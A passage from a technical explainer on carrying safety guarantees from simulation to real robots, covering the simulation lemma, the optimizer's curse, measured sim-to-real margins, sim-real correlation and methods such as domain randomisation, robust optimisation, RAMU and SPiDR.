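3. While the runs remain in the same state, the first two steps of the argument repeat. After H steps, the runs are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ.
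4. If the runs have stayed together throughout, either both have broken the constraint or neither has. The two risks can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the runs have separated.

This gives

|real risk − simulated risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

With ε = 0.001 and H = 200, Hε is 0.2, so the simulated risk can be off by up to 20 percentage points. The exact expression in the middle gives a tighter bound of about 18 points, so if the simulated risk is 1 per cent, the real risk could be as high as 19 per cent. A policy that stays within its safety limit in simulation can therefore exceed it in production, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) warn in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Guaranteeing an error below one percentage point over 200 steps would require ε to be below about 1 in 20,000.

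The same argument works for expected cost. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. By step t, the runs have separated with probability at most tε, so the expected costs of that step differ by at most tε. Adding up the discounted differences gives

|real expected cost − simulated expected cost| ≤ Σₜ γᵗtε = εγ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the expected cost can be off by 9.9. A violation at every step would give the largest possible cost, 100.

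*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this formula overstates the possible error, because tε, which is used as a probability, keeps growing past 1. Replacing tε with 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ lowers the bound from 9.9 to about 9.0. The correction matters more when the discount factor is closer to 1. With γ = 0.999, the largest possible total cost is 1,000, so the original bound of 999 is useless, while the corrected bound is about 500.

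### When the bound is reached and when it is loose

Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound holds in every case. A version of their two-state example fits the vehicle. Suppose the real brakes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, a failure counts as a violation, and the simulator leaves failures out. The simulated risk is zero, but the real risk over 200 steps is 18 per cent, exactly the bound. Testing can easily miss this omission. If the designers compared the simulator with 300 real steps, they would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no brake failures.

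The bound is usually much looser than this. The proof treats the first difference between the runs as permanent, but a policy that responds to its surroundings can bring them back together. A car that drifts 5 cm further from the centre of its lane than the simulator predicts will normally steer back. Without such corrections, a small error can grow. A robot that starts one degree off course is less than 2 cm out of place after a metre but 35 cm after 20 m. Some errors have no visible effect until much later. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot arm's early mistake can go unnoticed until the robot next handles an object.

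Total variation also ignores the size of an error. If the real dynamics and the simulator are both deterministic, placing the vehicle 1 mm from its true position gives a distance of 1, the same as placing it 100 m away, because the two distributions do not overlap in either case. The bound then allows the risk to be off by 100 percentage points. Bounds based on the Wasserstein distance avoid this problem because it measures how far the predicted position is from the true one.

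The missing brake delay also gives a total variation distance of 1, because the real vehicle is still at full speed when the simulated one has begun to slow. Yet the simulator's prediction for holding is correct unless μ lies between 0.566 and 0.637. The lemma is therefore more useful for showing how an error can accumulate than for estimating how wrong a particular decision is.

### Choosing the action that looks safest

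Under the lemma, the simulated risk can be too high or too low. But an agent that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk favours actions whose risk the simulator has underestimated.

Suppose an agent has 20 actions to choose from, each with a true risk of violation of 10 per cent, and simulates each one 10 times. Each action has a 35 per cent chance of getting through its 10 rollouts without a violation. On average seven of the 20 actions will do so, and the chance that at least one does is 99.98 per cent. The agent picks one of these and predicts a risk of zero, when the true risk is 10 per cent.

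Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that the option that looks best will, on average, turn out worse than estimated even if no estimate is biased, because choosing it favours options that were overrated by chance. The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures. They recommend Bayesian methods, which pull extreme estimates back towards plausible values.

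More rollouts also help. With 1,000 rollouts per action, the lowest of the 20 estimates would typically be about 8 per cent instead of zero. Another method, which takes less computation, is to choose an action and then simulate that action again with new random numbers. The new rollouts avoid the bias that selection introduces into the first set.

Neither method corrects errors in the simulator itself. Suppose every action still has a true risk of 10 per cent, but the simulator misjudges each one by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Even with unlimited rollouts, the lowest of the 20 predictions would be about 4.4 per cent on average, and repeating the chosen action's rollouts would give the same wrong answer. If the agent searched 1,000 such actions instead of 20, the lowest prediction would be even further from the true risk, at about 0.3 per cent on average.

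An agent avoids a harmless action if the simulator overestimates its risk, as PhysX would for a robot putting a can in a basket, and takes a dangerous one if the simulator underestimates its risk. Even if a simulator's errors average zero across all actions, it can greatly underestimate the risk of the actions the agent takes.

### Policies that exploit simulator faults

Training a policy in a simulator searches over an enormous number of possible behaviours, so the same effect can be much stronger. If a fault in the simulator makes some behaviour look good, training will tend to find it.

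Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on a real robot in a room and in a copy of that room in the Habitat simulator. In simulation, all but one of the policies reached the goal almost every time, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

Part of the cause was that robots in Habitat slid along any wall they touched, a common feature of video games that makes movement smoother for human players. Some policies had learned to use sliding to take shortcuts that in effect went through obstacles. The real robot stopped as soon as it touched anything. When the team turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.84. They chose this setting by testing 22 combinations of sliding and simulated motor noise on the same nine policies, so part of the improvement may be a selection effect. According to *What does really matter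 in image goal navigation?* (2025), sliding was still on by default six years later, and at least one published navigation system used it for training and testing.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected more cases in *AI Finds A Way*. In one, OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that made them pass through the wall. In another case, an agent trained in a learned imitation of the video game Doom found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming in the imitation but would not have protected it in the real game.

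Learned simulators can also be wrong about dangers missing from their data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes walking policies trained in simulators rebuilt from 10,000 rows of recordings, none of which contained a fall. The policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes in the single-network versions of these simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. Training had led them into states far from anything in the recordings, where the learned simulators' predictions were unreliable.

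Most of these policies were trained to earn rewards rather than to pass a safety check, but safety checks can have the same problem. If designers train a policy in the simulator that later checks its actions, the policy may have learned behaviours that look safe only because of that simulator's faults. Checking the actions in a different physics engine can expose some of these faults. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket, PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of them, but MuJoCo with its default settings did so in only 5 per cent. A second engine cannot expose a fault that it shares with the first, so if the designers have left the brake delay out of both, neither will predict the resulting crash.

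## Measuring the gap and adding it as a margin

Engineers can measure how far a simulator's predictions differ from what the real robot does and allow for an error of that size. If the simulator is never wrong by more than 20 cm, a policy that clears every obstacle by 30 cm in simulation will also clear every obstacle in reality. Engineers don't need to know whether the error comes from friction, delays or something nobody has thought of, as long as their measurements include errors as large as those the robot will meet in use.

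### The largest error in N trials

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, tried this on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a remotely operated laboratory at Georgia Tech. They used the same very simple model for both. It treats the robot as a point that moves forward at the commanded speed and turns at the commanded rate. The procedure has seven steps:

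1. Pick a random position, drive the robot to within 10 cm of it, and record the robot's state.
2. Pick a random command and give it to both the robot and the model, starting from that state.
3. After one step of the model (0.033 s for the wheeled robot, 0.1 s for the four-legged one), measure the distance between the robot's real state and the predicted one.
4. Continue the command for a second or so, so that the next trial starts somewhere unrelated.
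5. After N trials, take the largest distance, m.
6. Enlarge the model by adding a random disturbance d, of size at most m, to every step: s′ = f(s, a) + d.
7. Run the policy in the enlarged model on many random obstacle courses, and accept it if it is safe on all of them.

The guarantee for m comes from a short argument. Let q be the error that a share ε of all cases exceed. If m is at least q, it covers at least a share 1 − ε of cases. The method therefore fails only if every one of the N trials has an error below q. Each trial does so with probability 1 − ε, so all N do with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Hence

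confidence that m covers at least a share 1 − ε of cases = 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

The arithmetic is the same as in the 3/N rule for simulated runs without a violation, but each trial now needs a real robot. For the wheeled robots, 600 trials gave m = 0.198. Since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.049, this value covers the error in 99.5 per cent of cases with 95 per cent confidence. The team then checked m against 2,400 trials, and it exceeded the error in 99.5 per cent of them. For the four-legged robot they ran only 100 trials, which is enough to cover 97 per cent of cases with the same confidence.

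The figure of 0.198 combines metres and radians. The wheeled robot can drive less than 7 mm in one step, so most of the error is probably in its heading, but the enlarged model allows an equally large error in position.

Akella and colleagues tried at least ten versions of the navigation policy for each robot. They accepted a version only after 300 simulated runs had shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safe at least 99 per cent of the time. Testing more versions makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck, but 20,000 further simulated runs confirmed the 99 per cent figure for the chosen policies.

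They then tested the chosen policies on new random courses with the real robots. The wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 tests and the four-legged robot in all 10. With 95 per cent confidence, these results alone show only that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent for the wheeled robot and about 26 per cent for the four-legged robot. Any stronger claim depends on the measured gap and the argument built on it.

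### From one step to a whole run

The guarantee for m covers a single step, but the policies had to avoid obstacles for up to 200 steps. The standard way to extend it to a whole run is a union bound, which adds the probabilities of exceeding the margin at each step. For the wheeled robot that gives 200 × 0.5 per cent, or 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Even if the steps were independent, only about 37 per cent of runs would stay within the margin throughout. The team would have needed about 60,000 trials instead of 600 to bring the union bound down to 1 per cent.

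These numbers show that the one-step guarantee implies almost nothing about a whole run. The policies may still have been safe, because exceeding the margin does not necessarily cause a crash.

The guarantee also applies only to states and commands drawn in the same way as in the trials, where the robot drove to a random point and received a random command. In use, the policy chooses the commands, and these determine which states the robot visits. Suppose the uncovered 0.5 per cent of cases are sharp turns at full speed. If the policy makes such a turn whenever the robot gets close to an obstacle, the error would exceed the margin when it does the most harm. If no kind of case occurred more than ten times as often in use as in the trials, the uncovered share could rise to at most 5 per cent, but engineers usually don't know of any such limit.

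Random disturbances can also understate the effect of a structural error, which often points in the same direction every time. Two hundred errors of 1 mm in one direction add up to 20 cm, but in random directions they typically add up to about 1.4 cm. The disturbances in the enlarged model are larger than most of the errors the team measured, which partly compensates. A stricter check would assume the worst disturbance at every step.

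### Comparing whole runs

The union bound becomes unnecessary if each trial is a complete run. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, run two systems with the same input and record the largest distance between them at any time during the run. If that distance never exceeds m, the robot's clearance from a fixed obstacle differs between the two runs by at most m. This leads to a simple rule for carrying a result from one system to the other:

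- In simulation, the clearance is at least c with probability 1 − δ₁.
- The simulated and real runs stay within m of each other with probability 1 − δ₂.
- Therefore the real clearance is at least c − m with probability 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

The proof uses a union bound too, but over only two events instead of 200.

To find m, Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. They sort the distances from k paired runs and take the one in position (k + 1)(1 − δ₂), rounded up. For 95 per cent coverage, 19 runs are enough, and m is the largest of the 19 distances. The procedure above would need far more runs because its guarantee is stronger. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have collected, and a given set has about a 38 per cent chance of covering less than 95 per cent of future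 runs. If the engineers collect 59 runs and still set m to the largest distance, that chance falls to 5 per cent.

In a test with a simulated car, 50 paired runs gave a margin of 0.78 and 3,000 gave 0.71. Both margins covered at least 95 per cent of 1,000 new runs, so the extra data mainly removed unnecessary caution. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal prediction to learned models of the dynamics. It considers a union bound over the steps and a single bound for the whole run, and describes the single bound as more efficient.

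The designers of the braking vehicle could use this method on an empty stretch of the same road. They brake from 10 m/s 59 times, measure each stopping distance from the moment of the brake command, and compare it with the 7.8 m that the simulator predicts for μ = 0.65. Suppose the largest excess is 1.3 m, of which 1 m comes from a brake delay that the simulator leaves out. Using 1.3 m as the margin accounts for the delay even if the designers don't know about it. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, they can be 95 per cent confident that this margin covers at least 95 per cent of such stops. The program now adds 1.3 m to each predicted distance. It does not allow the vehicle to hold its speed, because that would leave only 9 m for a stop that may take 9.1 m, but it still allows immediate braking.

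The stops used to measure the margin must resemble the ones it is meant to cover. From 5 m/s, the delay adds only 0.5 m, so a margin measured at that speed could be too small at 10 m/s. Because the margin leaves some stops uncovered, the designers can guarantee only that the real vehicle's risk is at most 5 per cent, even if the simulated risk is zero. By the 3/N rule, lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 real stops.

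The distance between whole runs also depends on the policy, so if the designers change how the vehicle brakes, they have to collect new paired runs. One-step errors are easier to reuse, provided the new policy leads to similar states and actions.

Engineers can also compare only the safety score of each run, such as its smallest clearance, instead of the robot's path. Akella and colleagues searched a simulator for the walking test with the worst score, and also looked for the test in which the simulated and real scores differ most on average. They then subtracted that difference from the worst simulated score. If the worst simulated clearance is 50 cm and the largest average difference is 20 cm, the real clearance is at least 30 cm on average. An individual run could still end in a collision, because the bound applies only to the average.

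### A margin that varies with the state

A single margin has to cover the model's largest error, so it is too cautious wherever the error is smaller. If the model leaves out a brake delay of 0.1 s, the vehicle's stopping distance is 2 m longer than predicted at 20 m/s but only 20 cm longer at 2 m/s. A margin that grows with speed would be safe at 20 m/s and still let the vehicle creep forward in a car park.

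Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, compute such a margin as a function g(s, a) of the state and action. They place a grid over the state space so that every state lies within a distance h of a grid point. From each point, they run a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator for one step with every available action. They then fit a formula that is as low as possible while lying above all the measured differences between the two results.

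The formula still needs an allowance for the states between grid points. If the measured difference and the formula together can change by at most L per unit of distance, then moving from a grid point to any state near it can add at most L × h. The full margin is therefore

g(s, a) = fitted formula + L × h

The policy must satisfy its constraint at every step, for every error up to g(s, a). This solves both problems of the one-step method, because a bound that holds in every state needs no union bound over steps and applies whichever states the policy visits.

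In one test in the Gazebo simulator, a policy designed for the simple model drove a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, into an obstacle, while a policy designed with the margin reached its target. In another test, the margin kept a simulated pendulum within its limits, though from a smaller set of starting states. Using a finer grid, with h reduced from 0.011 to 0.0022, lowered the largest margin for the pendulum's angular velocity from 0.20 to 0.056 rad/s.

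Sangeerth and colleagues claim 100 per cent correctness for this function, but the claim depends on L, which they estimate from a finite number of samples. If the difference changes more sharply between two grid points than it did in the samples, the margin is too small there. When a robot hits a wall or a tyre starts to slide, the difference can jump, and then no finite L is large enough.

The grid also requires a very large number of comparisons. For the TurtleBot, h was 0.0087 and the state space covered a 10 m by 10 m area and every possible heading. Covering it takes at least 230 million starting states, and with 441 commands for each, about 100 billion comparisons. The team reports that the whole computation took 7.3 hours, so they presumably used a shortcut, such as the fact that a robot on an open floor moves the same way wherever it is. On a real robot, 100 billion steps of 0.01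 s would take over 30 years.

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaced the formula with a neural network, so engineers no longer have to guess the formula's form. Collecting the data and training the network took about a day and a half for another wheeled robot.

Both versions assume that the detailed simulator always gives the same result from the same state and action, so the original guarantee did not cover the random variation that Gazebo adds to sensing and movement. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a policy built with the 2024 method 1,000 times from the same starting state, and it collided 44 times.

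Their new version repeats every comparison 1,000 times and bounds the gap between the simple model's prediction and the simulator's average next state. It then adds an allowance for the error in that average, using Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality limits how often a quantity with a known variance can be far from its mean. For the TurtleBot, the failure probabilities add up to 4.05 per cent, which gives the stated guarantee of 95.95 per cent. The new policy had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

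That result is better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is about the average next state, and an average path can pass safely between two obstacles while individual runs hit one or the other. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, so it is doubtful that the 95.95 per cent holds for all states and commands together.

All three papers compare a simple model with a more detailed simulator, Gazebo or PyBullet, and assume that the detailed one is close to reality. Their margins therefore don't cover the gap between that simulator and the real world. If Gazebo leaves out a brake delay, for example, the margin won't account for it. Sangeerth and colleagues list measuring the gap with real data as future work. Until someone does that, Akella and colleagues' weaker guarantee has the advantage of being based on data from real robots.

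### Correlation between simulated and real results

Many robotics researchers instead judge a simulator by running several policies in simulation and in reality, then checking whether the policies that do well in one also do well in the other. They usually measure this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 if they have no linear relationship. Kadian and colleagues raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.84 by turning off sliding.

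Recent figures are often higher. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results for picking up objects and 752 real trials from another project. Its results for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks. Some simulators have had much less testing. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its ranking of three policies with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. The paper explains that recreating the simulated scenes accurately in the real world is very difficult.

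These figures come from the simulators' own developers. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on the same nine tasks, using five policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. Briefly training the policies on REALM data before testing them there raised REALM's correlation to 0.88.

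The averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions but only 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. Five policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With five data points, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

Correlation can also be high when the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, so researchers often report the mean maximum rank violation as well. *SimFoundry* (2026) calculates it by taking, for each policy, the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averaging these differences over all policies. This average was 0.03 for REALM and 0.13 for SIMPLER, so REALM's mistakes mostly involved policies that were almost equally good in reality.

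### Why a good ranking can come with the wrong risk

Suppose three policies have real risks of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, and the simulator predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. The simulator ranks the policies correctly and the correlation is 1, but every prediction is ten times too low. A safety check that applied a limit of 0.5 per cent to these predictions would approve all three policies, even though their real risks exceed the limit.

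*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious version of this problem. It tested three policies that control a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. Each policy did two tasks, one among clutter and one that involved opening a drawer with an object in the way. For each policy and task, there were 30 runs in the original scene and 30 in changed scenes, where the target looked different or the objects had moved. The same tests were run in simulation.

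The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task. For breaking a safety rule, such as knocking something over, it was 0.09. These are the numbers of runs with a violation in the changed scenes:

| Violations in 30 runs | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clutter, real | 17 | 20 | 16 |
| Drawer, simulated | 4 | 6 | 9 |
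| Drawer, real | 19 | 14 | 4 |

In the changed clutter scenes, the policies completed the task in 41 of 90 simulated runs and 49 of 90 real ones, so the simulator predicted success quite well. But the simulated runs had no violations, while the real runs had 53. In the drawer task, the order of the three policies by number of violations in simulation was the reverse of the real order.

More simulation would not have helped. Across the benchmark, seven versions of the policies made 5,775 simulated runs among clutter without a violation, although in some runs the robot never touched anything. Taken at face value, that puts the risk below about 0.05 per cent.

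Part of the difference may come from the experiment itself, because the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real violations while a program judged the simulated ones. Even so, a designer who relied on the correlation for task success would have had no warning of the violations. Completing a task and avoiding damage probably depend on different parts of the simulator. Reaching a target depends mostly on vision and movement, but knocking over a neighbouring object can depend on light contact, which simulators often get wrong.

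A more useful check is the average difference between simulated and real rates. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, reports it alongside the correlation. In Peng and colleagues' study, the violation rate over all the runs was 13 per cent in simulation and 34 per cent in reality, a difference of −21 percentage points. The average difference can still be close to zero if the simulator underestimates some policies' risks and overestimates others', so designers need to compare the rates for each policy and type of scene separately.

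Correlation is still useful for deciding which of several policies to try first on a real robot, but it is much less useful for rare accidents. Thirty real runs of each policy are enough to distinguish one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 30 per cent. But if the policies cause an accident at most once in 1,000 runs, thirty runs of each will usually show no accidents, so the correlation can't be calculated.

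## Allowing for error with varied and pessimistic simulators

Measuring a margin takes many runs of the real robot. Designers who cannot do that many runs can instead train the policy in many different simulators, or penalise it for entering states where the simulators' predictions look unreliable. Both methods are carried out in simulation, so neither can respond to an error that is undetectable there.

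### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy across many simulators, drawing their parameters at random, usually once per run. Training still maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below d, but both averages now cover the random parameters as well as the random events within a run. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as a range of simulators broad enough to include the real world. For example, a policy trained on roads with μ from 0.5 to 0.8 cannot rely on μ being 0.65.

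Muratore and colleagues trace randomised simulation back to the Monte Carlo method, published in 1949. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training, and arguably became the first to successfully transfer a controller from simulation to a real robot. Programs now commonly vary masses, friction, motor efficiency, delays and sensor noise. They cannot vary everything, because the computing time needed to cover the combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

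The designers also have to choose the ranges. A narrow range can miss the real conditions, and a very broad one wastes the policy's capacity on conditions it will never meet. *Physical AI* points out that neither covers contact effects that the simulator leaves out. Some programs adjust the ranges automatically during training, but only for the parameters someone chose to vary.

### Why passing on average is not enough

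Suppose the vehicle has to stop at a line, instead of an obstacle, 10 m ahead. The cost is how far it overruns the line, and the ceiling is 0.5 m. The program trains the policy on three equally likely roads.

| Road | Overrun after holding speed for 0.1 s | Overrun after braking at once |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5 | 1.19 m | 0.19 m |
| μ = 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| μ = 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 m | 0.06 m |

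Holding stays within the ceiling on average, so training allows it. But if μ is 0.5 on the real road, the vehicle overruns by more than twice the permitted distance every time. Braking at once would have stayed within the ceiling on all three roads.

A policy can break the constraint even when every simulator is close to reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. Each can lead either to a state that brings both reward and cost at every later step or to a state that brings neither. Suppose that in every simulator the first action has a 51 per cent chance of leading to the rewarding state, and the second has a 50 per cent chance. In reality, the chances are 52 and 51 per cent. If the ceiling on cost corresponds to a 51 per cent chance, training picks the first action, which breaks the constraint in reality.

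Any smaller error has the same effect, although the excess cost is smaller too. This happens because a policy trained to maximise reward tends to use up its whole cost allowance, which leaves no room for even a slight error in the simulators.

### Preparing for the worst dynamics

Robust optimisation replaces the average with a worst case. The designers choose a set P of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as all the dynamics that are plausible given the data. *Fuz-RL* (2026) uses everything within a fixed distance of a best-guess model. The policy then has to solve

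maximise (lowest expected reward over P) subject to (highest expected cost over P) ≤ d

If the real dynamics are in P, the real expected cost cannot exceed the highest expected cost over P, so it is at most d. This guarantee holds without real trials of the policy or any assumption about which member of P is most likely. In the stop-line example, requiring the guarantee would rule out holding.

For every policy it considers, the program has to find the dynamics that are worst for that policy, and these may differ for the reward and the cost. This search can be intractable for a general set P. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows general sets, but only by assuming that the worst-case values are already available.

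Researchers commonly simplify the search by assuming the set is rectangular, which means that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action (*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025)). This can make the policy too cautious. Suppose the vehicle might hit an obstacle ahead if the road is slippery, and might later stop so sharply that the car behind runs into it if the road is grippy. If μ is constant, only one of these accidents can happen on a given trip. A rectangular set also includes trips on which the road is slippery near the obstacle and grippy later, so the policy has to guard against both accidents on the same trip.

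Another approach is to train an adversary, a second policy that interferes with the first policy's actions to cause failures. This approximates the worst case without searching through P, but it would be dangerous if any of the training took place on a real machine.

### A compromise between the average and the worst case

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) gives bad outcomes extra weight but still counts the better ones. Its method, RAMU, collects data in a single training environment. In the paper's experiments, RAMU made five altered copies of each recorded step by increasing or decreasing each state variable's movement by up to 20 per cent. It then estimated the future cost from each altered state and averaged the five estimates, with weights of about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 per cent from worst to best.

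They prove that this is equivalent to a worst case over probability distributions, in which probability may shift towards the more harmful models up to a limit set by the weights. Models that the designers' distribution excludes still get no probability, so the guarantee depends on that distribution as well as on the weights.

Queeney and Benosman trained policies for five simulated balancing and walking tasks and tested them in simulators with altered physics. These are the shares of tests in which the policies met the constraint:

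| Training method | Constraint met |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training in one simulator | 51% |
| Domain randomisation of a parameter that the tests did not vary | 55% |
| Domain randomisation of the parameter that the tests varied | 76% |
| RAMU | 80% |
| Training against an adversary | 82% |

Randomising the wrong parameter was barely better than not randomising at all, but RAMU did well without information about which parameter would change. A stricter method, which guards against the worst individual models, met the constraint in 87 per cent of tests and earned slightly less reward (*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023)). None of these tests involved a real robot.

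### SPiDR's bound

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation", keeps the average over random simulators but adds a penalty to the cost. It starts from a version of the simulation lemma that uses the Wasserstein distance. Let D be that distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. If both are deterministic, D is the distance between the two next states. Let L be the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

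An error of size D at one step changes the expected future cost by at most L × D. Adding up these changes over the whole run, with later ones discounted by γ per step, gives

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × average D

The average D covers the states and actions that the policy reaches in the simulators, with early steps counting for more.

The bound requires L to be finite, which rules out sudden jumps in the expected cost. If every collision has a cost of 1, the vehicle's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when its distance from the obstacle falls below its stopping distance, so no finite L is large enough. The kinetic energy of the impact would be a more suitable cost because it rises gradually from zero.

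Since the last term is an average over simulated steps, the program can add it to the cost of each step:

penalised cost = c(s, a) + [γL/(1 − γ)] × (largest D among the simulators)

By the theorem, if a policy's penalised cost, averaged over the simulators, is at most d, then its real cost is also at most d. This follows because the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus the error term, and the penalty is at least as large as the error term. The real dynamics don't have to match any of the simulators, but some policy must meet the stricter constraint.

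### Disagreement in place of the real error

Nobody can calculate D without knowing the real dynamics. SPiDR therefore replaces it with the disagreement among n simulators about the next state:

υ(s, a) = the variance of the n predictions, summed over the state variables

The penalised cost becomes c + λυ, where λ is a weight that the designers choose. Training works as follows:

1. Draw many parameter settings at random and start a run in each of the resulting simulators.
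2. Let the policy choose an action.
3. Simulate that action from the same state in n further simulators, also drawn at random, and compute υ from their predictions.
4. Record the reward and the penalised cost, then continue the run from the next state in its own simulator.
5. Train the policy on these runs with any method for constrained reinforcement learning.

Only the third step and the penalty differ from ordinary domain randomisation.

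For the braking vehicle, suppose the simulators draw μ from the posterior with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.05. After 0.1 s of full braking, their predictions of the speed have a standard deviation of about 0.05 m/s, so υ is about 0.0024. When the vehicle holds its speed, or brakes gently enough to keep the tyres well within their grip, their predictions are identical and υ is zero. The penalty therefore favours a policy that brakes early and gently over one that relies on a full stop whose length depends on μ.

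If the dynamics are random, υ also includes randomness that every simulator reproduces correctly, because the program draws one random next state from each simulator. The policy may then avoid an action whose outcome is unpredictable but harmless.

### Tests on a race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on two real robots. The first was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost assigned to a collision increased with the car's speed. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its cost was 1 at every step when any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where legs can collide and damage the robot.

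The team evaluated the policies in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. With domain randomisation alone, the policies met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots. With SPiDR, the policies met the limit on both real robots.

The extra caution did little to reduce reward. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the other policies often drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved to the real robot. RAMU followed the commands in about 12 per cent of Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. But RAMU used its default settings and trained without domain randomisation, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well a version tuned for this robot would do.

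These trials are enough to reveal a large violation of an average cost limit, but too few to show that rare accidents are unlikely.

On three simulated tasks, the team tried values of n, the number of simulators used to measure disagreement, from 1 to 128. With eight or more, the policies met the constraint on all three tasks, and with up to 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomisation. The method also worked for a simulated cart-pole controlled from camera images, because the program can measure disagreement between the simulators' internal states instead of between images.

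### Faults that the simulators share

Simulators can give similar predictions that are all wrong. Suppose every simulator leaves out the 0.1 s brake delay. A tenth of a second after the command to brake from 10 m/s, the simulated vehicles have slowed to 9.36 ± 0.05 m/s, while the real vehicle is still travelling at 10 m/s. The simulators' shared error of 0.64 m/s is about 13 times as large as the 0.05 m/s spread among them.

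The disagreement would be the same whether the real delay were zero or a full second. It can even shrink as the designers collect more data. After 400 test stops, the standard deviation of μ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and υ falls by a factor of 100. Unless the designers raise λ, this better knowledge of the road makes the policy less cautious about a fault in the brakes.

An appendix to the SPiDR paper states when disagreement can stand in for the real error. With high probability,

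largest D ≤ C₁υ + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, and ε is an upper limit on how far the real dynamics are from the average of the simulators. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this distance, and it is infinite if something happens in reality that has zero probability in every simulator. The real vehicle is still travelling at 10 m/s after 0.1 s of braking, but none of the simulators predicts this because they leave out the delay. No finite ε is large enough, so the theorem's assumption fails.

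In a less extreme case, ε would be finite but large. The theorem also assumes that the simulated next states always have some minimum spread, which allows a large enough λ to make up for the ε term. But the required λ depends on ε, which the designers cannot measure by training in simulation. The constants in the proof also grow with the number of possible states, so the bound does not strictly apply to a robot whose position can vary continuously.

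Adding a random delay to the simulators would solve the problem for the vehicle, but the designers would first have to suspect the brakes. If half of the simulators had a delay of 0.1 s, υ just after the brake command would be about 40 times as large as with friction alone.

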